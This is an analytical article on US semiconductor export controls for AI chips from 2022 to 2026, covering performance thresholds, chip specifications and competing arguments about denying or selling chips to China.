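# Effects of semiconductor export controls on frontier AI development and international norms

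## How AI chips are restricted and why

Semiconductor export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of computer chips, and of the machines and memory needed to make them, to particular countries or buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such rules to the chips that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep the most capable chips out of China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, tightened them repeatedly up to 2025, then loosened them for one class of chip in January 2026.

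The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mostly military reasons for the first of these rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research and so makes it hard for a seller to tell how a product will be used. The controls therefore apply to the chip itself, whoever in China wants to buy it. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put more weight on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, which the bureau said could help in designing weapons and planning operations.

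### Why compute matters

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters by running the model on a huge body of text, images or code, measuring the errors in its output, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce them, and repeating the process. Inference is running the trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of multiplications at once. The computing power that training and inference require is usually called "compute".

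As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the early controls, would train it in about 18 days if they sustained 40 per cent of their peak speed. The same number of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia later made for China, would need about four months at the same percentage of their peak speed.

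Developers want more compute because a model's errors fall along a fairly predictable curve when its parameters, data and compute increase together, a pattern known as scaling. The curve flattens, so each further gain requires a much larger increase than the last. Newer models also do better when they use more compute to work through a question, so inference now takes up a large share of chips too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Chips have improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a standard precision for AI, doubled about every 1.4 years. Developers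 made up the difference by buying many more chips and running them for longer, so the number of chips a country can buy matters as well as their quality.

Compute also appeals to governments because they can monitor and restrict it. Ansari lists three properties that set it apart from data, algorithms and trained models: large training runs draw enough power to be detectable, governments can prevent buyers from getting the chips, and operations can be counted. An algorithm, by contrast, can leave the country with a researcher who remembers it. Ansari cautions that the controls depend on someone being able to check where a chip goes after its sale and what its owner does with it, but do not provide a way to do this.

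### Who makes the chips

A few companies dominate nearly every step of the AI chip supply chain. American companies, led by Nvidia and followed by AMD and Google, design most of the leading AI chips, using software that comes largely from American suppliers. Few of them own factories for such chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced ones by printing and etching circuits on silicon wafers. The printing requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment.

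An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC or a packaging firm joins the memory and processor into one unit, and server makers mount these units in racks for data centres. The largest owners of these data centres are the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The United States therefore controls design and some of the essential tools, while most of the manufacturing happens in partner countries.

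### How a control works

The legal basis for the chip restrictions is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises the Commerce Department to list controlled items and to require an export licence, meaning government permission before shipment, for sending them to a given country or buyer. The Act also lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issue final rules without prior notice and comment, as the bureau notes in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau has wanted to act quickly. When some companies complained that the 2022 rule gave them too little time to prepare, it answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts.

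Exporters can sell restricted items if they get a licence, and their chances depend largely on the standard officials use to review applications. A "presumption of denial" means officials refuse unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to approve. "Case-by-case review" means they weigh each application individually, and a "presumption of approval" means they normally approve. The 2022 rule applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips for China, and a more lenient standard to chipmaking items bound for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or certain partner countries.

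The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign-made chips that American law would not ordinarily govern, such as those a Taiwanese factory ships to Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip when three conditions hold: the chip exceeds the performance limits; it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant or major plant component that is itself such a product; and the seller knows that it is going to China. Advanced factories everywhere use American tools, so nearly every advanced chip meets the second condition.

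Besides limiting items, the agency keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations to which suppliers may not ship controlled goods without a licence. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. In October 2022 it tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, by requiring licences for many more foreign-made goods. The agency can also write to a single company to require a licence for a particular sale, without publishing a new rule.

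### Measuring a chip

To draw a line between permitted and restricted chips, the agency needed a number. The one it settled on is total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in October 2023 as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In one such step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the speed that a maker prints on its data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers going in. Multiplying by it stops a maker from appearing to double a chip's performance by halving the precision: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. That figure is the main threshold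 of the October 2023 rule. Where precisions give different answers the highest counts, and sellers must leave out the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a data-centre contractor's guide to the 2026 rule, multiplies that by 16 to get a TPP of 15,832. The H100 has the same processor with less memory, so its TPP is the same, 3.3 times the threshold. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under half the threshold. That is consistent with the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, which puts the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, at 23.6 times the H20 and 3.54 times the H200, implying a TPP of about 2,375 for the H20.

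| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link speed to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (for China) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

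### The limits and the chips made to fit them

The first rule, issued in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to reach the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a limit reproduced in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Link speed matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions, and the H100 met them easily. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe these as basically the same chips with slower links and, in the H800's case, less capacity for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing. For AI work, both calculated as fast as the originals.

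In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed condition because it had concluded that chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to trigger the control, which therefore covered the A800 and H800. The agency also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling the power of one restricted chip from several small ones. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers of these chips could notify the agency and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence.

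The H20 falls just below these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. It was the strongest chip Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence.

The same rule also required sellers to get a licence for more countries through which chips might reach China, although the agency presumed approval for most of them. Sellers also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre was. The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on someone else's chips abroad. The agency only asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible further regulation of such rentals.

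The next package of controls, issued in December 2024, targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory because, according to the agency, advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, that generally permits the old HBM2 standard and restricts HBM2e and everything later. The limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed on sale while Chinese designers could no longer buy the same memory separately. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports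 that the package also controlled 24 new types of chipmaking equipment and made 140 additions to the Entity List. The AI Diffusion Rule, a scheme for rationing chips by country, followed a month later, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. During inference a chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia, through a notice to the company rather than a published rule, that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth. In July it changed course and said it would grant the licences.

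On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. Both chips were standard products. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, which is 6.7 times that of the H20, and it has faster memory.

Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is well inside both limits. The MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer generation does not qualify. The B300, for example, has a TPP of roughly 56,000.

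Under the new route, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name any intended remote users in China and seven other countries. Chips shipped to China directly from abroad stay under the presumption of denial. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers for domestic use. The earlier practice of designing chips for China therefore does not work under this route, because a chip sold only in China would have no American sales to count toward the cap.

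Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that allowing H200 exports cut the gap between the best Nvidia chip available in the United States and the best one exportable to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, the same gap the 2022 rule would have left. Their figures compare individual chips by peak arithmetic performance. China's total compute also depends on how many licences the agency grants, how many chips Chinese firms buy or rent by other means and how many they make themselves.

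Three questions follow from this history. Have the controls slowed frontier AI development, in China or anywhere else? How have they affected the firms that design, make and buy the chips? Does control over chips give the United States more influence over the AI rules that other countries adopt, or less?

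## The argument for denying chips to China

The case for denying advanced chips to China has four steps. First, China lacks compute more than any other input to AI. Second, it cannot make enough advanced chips at home. Third, more compute leads to better models, and the advantage grows as those models take over AI research. Fourth, the country with the best models shapes the rules that other countries follow.

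The fullest statement of this case is *2028* (2026), a policy paper released in May by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It competes with Chinese open-source models, a point that *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. Anthropic has also turned away business on the same grounds. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve firms majority-owned by Chinese entities, according to its Senate testimony (Chhabra, 2025).

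### Compute as the scarce input

Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that, apart from chips, China matches or surpasses the United States in everything AI needs, including data, researchers, algorithms and electricity. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is defending controls he helped develop while working on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. Chhabra made the narrower claim that chips and chipmaking tools are the most significant "controllable" factor in whether China closes the gap.

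Chinese developers also say they are short of chips. DeepSeek, one of the best known, has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint. Companies that want more chips have a reason to complain, but some have also turned customers away. According to an essay from the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, Zhipu AI cut daily new sign-ups for its coding service to 20 per cent of their earlier level after demand overwhelmed its servers.

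McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, mainly because Chinese companies do not build data centres they lack the chips to fill. Anthropic says Chinese developers also lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. If so, lifting the controls would help Chinese companies less than McGuire expects.

McGuire argues that China's best chip factories are stuck at an older manufacturing process because they cannot buy the equipment for newer ones, and that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is therefore falling further behind Nvidia. He estimates that if Nvidia shipped three million H200 chips to China in 2026, the new computing power available to China that year would more than triple. Those H200s would make up about 9 per cent of the computing power he expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Huawei's 2026 chips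 would supply only about 4 per cent as much as Nvidia's total, even though he assumes Huawei's output will be well above public estimates, at two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

China would gain the equivalent of about 4.3 million H200s in 2026, with three million imported and roughly 1.3 million from Huawei. Huawei's best chip at the time of the estimate had about 80 per cent of the H200's total processing performance. The model due to replace it has less, so four million of the newer chips in 2027 would equal fewer than 3.2 million H200s. McGuire concludes that the sales would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If the imports were divided among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, each company could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then in operation.

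The three million figure is an assumption, and the result depends on Beijing allowing the imports. China had already turned away the weaker H20, which McGuire interprets as a negotiating tactic. He also counts only compute that China can legally acquire at home. The more chips Chinese developers already smuggle in or rent abroad, the smaller the relative boost from legal sales. Anthropic's paper is not an independent estimate, because it cites the same ratios of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

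Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, doubts that national totals are the right measure. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, more than half of them Nvidia chips designed to comply with American export limits. But a developer trains a frontier model on one large cluster, so China needs only enough chips for one company to build such a cluster. Harithas thought China could probably match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and perhaps the next ones, which would have several hundred thousand. He expects China to have difficulty later, because if a single model requires millions of chips by 2030, a mixture of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough.

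### How a lead could compound

Anthropic argues that clever engineering can't replace chips, because engineering advances themselves require chips. Researchers find more efficient training methods by running experiments, and a company with more compute can run more of them. Each improvement then makes its existing chips more productive. Once AI models do much of the research, compute also determines how many of them a company can run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that this has begun. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

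Some supporters of denying chips to China want a fixed limit on chip sales instead of one that rises as China's own chips improve. McGuire, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, described the original policy as seeking "as large of a lead as possible" because gains compound over time. He argued that a policy of selling China chips slightly better than its best domestic ones gives American chip makers a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are.

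Anthropic believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it does not show how it arrived at the range. A rough calculation gives a sense of what it would take. McGuire puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year. If two countries devote the same share of their chips to such runs, the one with less compute reaches a given size of run later by

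delay in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(4.2).

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened the controls. That ratio implies that China would be about 20 months behind in compute, while a threefold gap, close to Harithas's count of chips, implies about nine months. China's AI capabilities would lag by less than its compute, because a follower can use efficiency improvements made since the leader's training run and so needs less compute to reach the same level.

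Whether the lead compounds depends largely on how long those improvements stay with the company that found them. They spread through published research, departing staff and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Anthropic put the American lead in May at no less than several months, and argued that Chinese developers had stayed that close through distillation, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. That argument makes it harder to test whether the lead compounds, since supporters of the claim can blame any short lag on loopholes. It would be fairer to test whether the lag grows as the loopholes narrow.

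### Two scenarios for 2028

In Anthropic's first scenario, the United States has closed off the supply of restricted chips, curbed distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a much stronger model in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies win customers only in a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and the coalition that sets its rules. The lead also gives the United States more to bargain with when it wants cooperation from Beijing.

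In the second scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, using older chips. China can spare these chips because American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, help meet demand at home. Authoritarian governments then shape the norms for AI.

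Chip controls are only one of three policies that differ between the two scenarios, so a 12-month American lead in 2028 would not by itself show that the controls had worked. Anthropic also leaves out two possibilities that critics take seriously. The United States could tighten the controls and see China catch up anyway, or it could relax them and stay well ahead.

Anthropic presents a large lead as good for safety too. When rivals are level, it argues, companies rush out models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that his support for export controls did not really conflict with his worry about a race. His September essay called for slower AI development. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical response, the essay holds that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over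 China. On that reasoning, a lead of 18 months gives American developers up to 18 months for additional safety work. They may not use it because they also compete with one another, so Amodei's plan includes limits agreed among companies in democratic countries.

The other safety claim is that talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could give Beijing a reason to act, for instance against Taiwan, before the lead becomes permanent. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the September essay by accusing the United States of seeking technological hegemony. A public rebuke reveals little about what China would accept in private, but it shows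 that Beijing sees the controls and the offer of cooperation as parts of one policy.

### Whether controls must be watertight

One objection is that chips still reach China despite the controls. Anthropic itself notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China.

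The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that the controls were never meant to stop every chip. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, at high prices and without warranties or updates. A large training run needs thousands of matching chips to work together for weeks, and a developer who cannot count on the next shipment will struggle to repeat or enlarge it. The risk of prosecution also discourages lenders and business partners. The Asia Society essay makes a similar point about legal substitutes. It estimates that the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and that the share of chips that work is about a third of TSMC's. On this view, the controls are meant to push Chinese developers towards worse hardware.

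The reply is right that a control can slow a rival without stopping every shipment, but the length of the delay depends on how much the control adds to the rival's costs. A developer with a fixed budget who pays 50 per cent more for each chip gets a third less compute. At the growth rate McGuire gives, that is a delay of only about three months. To produce a lead of a year or more, the controls have to limit how much compute China can get, however much it pays.

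The foundation's account of the black market also does not fit rented compute. A Chinese company that rents a data centre in Southeast Asia gets large numbers of matching chips, with maintenance, for as long as the contract lasts. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way, and for that reason wants the law to cover remote access as well as sales. If the charges in the Supermicro case are true, the quantity involved is also hard to call a small batch. The cost-raising defence therefore works best against occasional smuggling, and answering the whole objection would require evidence on total volumes.

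### What each version predicts

People who favour denial want it for different reasons, and the same evidence can support one reason and undermine another.

Keeping AI from China's armed forces was the main purpose of the 2022 rule and remains a central aim for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. McGuire told ChinaTalk that AI compute would matter in warfare for logistics and decision-making, cyberattacks, and autonomous weapons. Thousands of drones that constantly query a model would require very large inference clusters. If denying chips to the military works, China should field such systems later and in smaller numbers. A chip shortage at commercial developers is weak evidence that this is happening, because the state can give its armed forces priority for whatever chips the country has. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms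 of unmanned vehicles.

Those who want to slow China's frontier models should expect the capability lag, the time Chinese models take to match American ones, to lengthen as the gap in compute widens. Harithas would expect the clearest effect towards 2030, so a short lag today counts less against his version of the argument than against Anthropic's. The Asia Society essay implies that Chinese companies may instead keep building competitive models but lack the compute to serve them to users around the world. If those companies rationed access and held only a small share of foreign markets, that would support the essay's view even if their models were nearly as good as American ones. If the lag stayed short for years after the United States had closed the main loopholes, that would be strong evidence against the claim that compute decides who leads.

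Others value the controls as bargaining power. McGuire argues that the United States can hurt China more than China can hurt it in a trade dispute. When China restricted rare-earth magnets and American carmakers warned of shutdowns, he says, the United States could have threatened to cut off the TSMC-made chips that the Chinese carmaker BYD needs, then withdrawn the threat once China backed down. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) apply the idea to AI safety, arguing that China will not sign a deal to pace AI development if it would stay permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade if that is what it takes to get a mutual deal.

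The bargaining version of the argument predicts that China will make concessions to obtain chips or avoid losing them. China's rejection of the H20 seems to count against this prediction, but if McGuire is right that Beijing was holding out for better chips, China still wanted chips. Bargaining is also hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead, because a threat to cut off supply works only if China is getting something it could lose, and an offer to relax the controls works only if the United States is willing to give up part of its advantage.

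## The argument for selling chips and spreading American technology

Many opponents of strict controls also want the United States to lead in AI. They argue that it leads when the rest of the world, including China, builds on American chips and software, and that forcing any customer to find another supplier weakens its position.

The best-known advocate of this view is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until his resignation, which the company announced in November 2026. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely to China, so his forecasts need support from people with less at stake. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, shares his conclusion but acknowledges that it suits Nvidia.

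### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang denied that the controls could keep China from building powerful models. Chinese factories can make chips at 7 nanometres, an older manufacturing process, and Huang considered them roughly as good as Nvidia's H100 generation. These chips use more electricity for the same work, but China has power to spare and can connect more of them. He added that better algorithms can raise performance tenfold, while transistors improve by only about 25 per cent a year.

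McGuire's estimates support Huang on chip quality but not on quantity, since they put Huawei's total output far below Nvidia's. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered only "millions".

The rest of Huang's argument concerns software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform, and tune a model's code to the chip it will run on, so switching to another maker's chip means rewriting and retesting that code. Huang says that half the world's AI developers are in China and that China contributes more open models than any other country. While those developers use Nvidia's chips, a business in Africa or Southeast Asia that downloads one of their models will find that it runs best on American hardware. If they have to use Huawei's chips, the model will run best on those instead, which gives the business a reason to buy from Huawei. A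 ban also leaves Huawei with customers who can't buy elsewhere, and their orders pay for better chips that it can later export.

Huang wanted Nvidia to compete for the Chinese market, but he also wanted American developers to get the newest chips first and in the greatest numbers.

Patel doubted that the lock-in was so strong, because Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and years of selling Teslas and iPhones in China did not stop Chinese rivals from dominating there. Huang replied that drivers can easily change brands, whereas computing platforms are hard to replace. Both points are sound, but they apply to different customers. A large AI developer can rewrite its code for other chips, while a small business usually uses whatever works without extra effort. Lock-in should therefore be weakest among frontier developers, the companies whose access to chips matters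 most to supporters of the controls.

Patel also asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in China and yet add little to what China can do. Huang answered that buyers use what they can get when they have no better choice. That explains why Huawei has grown under the controls, but it does not show that better chips would leave China's capabilities unchanged. Huang accepted that sales would give China more compute and thought the benefit to American technology was worth it.

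Selling chips to China also creates dependence only if Chinese firms are willing to buy them. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Beijing has discouraged state-linked firms from adopting the H200. It quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, who says that keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic" after decades of Chinese industrial policy, although he grants that a self-sufficient China would be more likely to surprise the United States. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, thinks China will probably build a complete AI chip industry eventually. If so, selling chips makes China dependent only temporarily, while giving it compute it can use immediately.

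Supporters of sales add that Chinese revenue helps pay for the next generation of American chips. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, counters that demand for compute exceeds supply. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes elsewhere, a Chinese order mostly displaces another order. The revenue argument would be stronger if supply caught up with demand.

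### Whether superintelligence is near

In February 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *If superintelligence isn't imminent*, a commentary arguing that whether to restrict chip sales to China depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence is a few years away and only the best American chips can produce it, delaying China for those years would let American companies get there first and gain a permanent advantage, worth far more than the lost chip sales. If AI instead improves slowly and rival models become interchangeable, a short lead would bring little, while the controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.

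The commentary argued that the slower course was more likely. It said scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. It expected future progress to come from useful applications such as coding tools. It also cited Zhipu's GLM-5 model, which it said was similar to American products in coding ability and relied entirely on Chinese chips.

AI has since advanced too quickly for that judgement to stand. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every part of it, but the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

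Gains on practical work have been large too. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent matched professional quality on 2.5 per cent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

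Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. But the Brookings argument depends on superintelligence being remote, and even the one-in-five chance given by a sceptic is a large risk to set aside when the possible loss is permanent.

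The argument for strict controls also depends on certain conditions. The commentary's question about timing comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they also ask whether other countries can easily copy a breakthrough and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each of the three questions give eight possible worlds. If Chinese companies could copy superintelligence within months, controls might achieve little even if superintelligence is close. The argument also depends on how much recent progress came from more compute and how much from better methods, which benchmark scores do not measure. Huang claimed that Anthropic had trained Mythos, one of its strongest models, on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity.

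A lead of a few months can be valuable even if AI never surpasses people at everything, so the Brookings commentary sets too high a bar for strict controls. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and gave American companies early access so they could fix those vulnerabilities. Patel argued that the American advantage in compute had made this head start possible.

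### Adoption before invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the greatest economic gains from a general-purpose technology go to the country that spreads it most widely. Nearly every industry can use such technologies, which include the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and no country can keep one to itself for long. Ding argues that spreading one widely depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs. He doubts that getting to a breakthrough first decides which country becomes most powerful.

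Ding explains his historical cases in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast from the American economic policy group EIG. France produced many of the major inventions of the first Industrial Revolution, but more people in Britain understood applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913 the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for doctorates, yet pulled ahead because it trained more mechanical engineers. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but did not spread computers as widely through its other industries, especially services.

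Adoption takes time because businesses have to reorganise. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Ding expects that AI will similarly take several decades to have a significant effect on the economy.

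Ding acknowledges a serious objection, that AI might speed up its own development. This looks more pressing than it did in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Ding replies that people would still have to oversee AI systems and reorganise work around them. His reply is more convincing for hospitals and factories than for AI research, where the users are also the engineers and can change their methods quickly.

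American policy has moved partly in Ding's direction. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to promote exports of the American "AI technology stack", a package of everything from chips to models and applications. The same day, he ordered faster federal permits for data centres and the power plants and power lines that serve them. Huang calls energy the bottom of AI's five layers and warns that a shortage could hold the United States back.

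Ding's theory supports the power-supply policy more directly than the export policy, because businesses can't use AI widely without data centres, which need electricity. Exports earn money and may spread American standards, but much of the productivity gain goes to the buyer's economy. The theory even provides a reason to refuse chips to China, since Chinese businesses would need a great deal of inference compute to adopt AI throughout the economy. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, recommends domestic investment in the skills and systems that spread a technology instead of concentrating on a lead in innovation.

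### The Cold War precedent

People who doubt the controls also point to the Soviet Union. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions through a committee known as CoCom, which listed computers, machine tools and other technology that members should not sell to the Soviet bloc. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, report that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect found no substantial evidence that it was significant. The United States relaxed its policy in 1969 and tightened it ten years later, yet the Soviet Union never caught up.

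They attribute the gap mainly to the Soviet economy, which made poor use of the technology it did obtain. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an American Foreign Service Association article, describes a 1975 survey which found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all compete for the same IBM computer.

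Other evidence suggests that the controls mattered. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a history of CoCom, cites Philip Hanson's conclusion that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. It also cites Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work and estimated in 1978 that controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that the Soviet Union had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within about a decade by acquiring Western technology.

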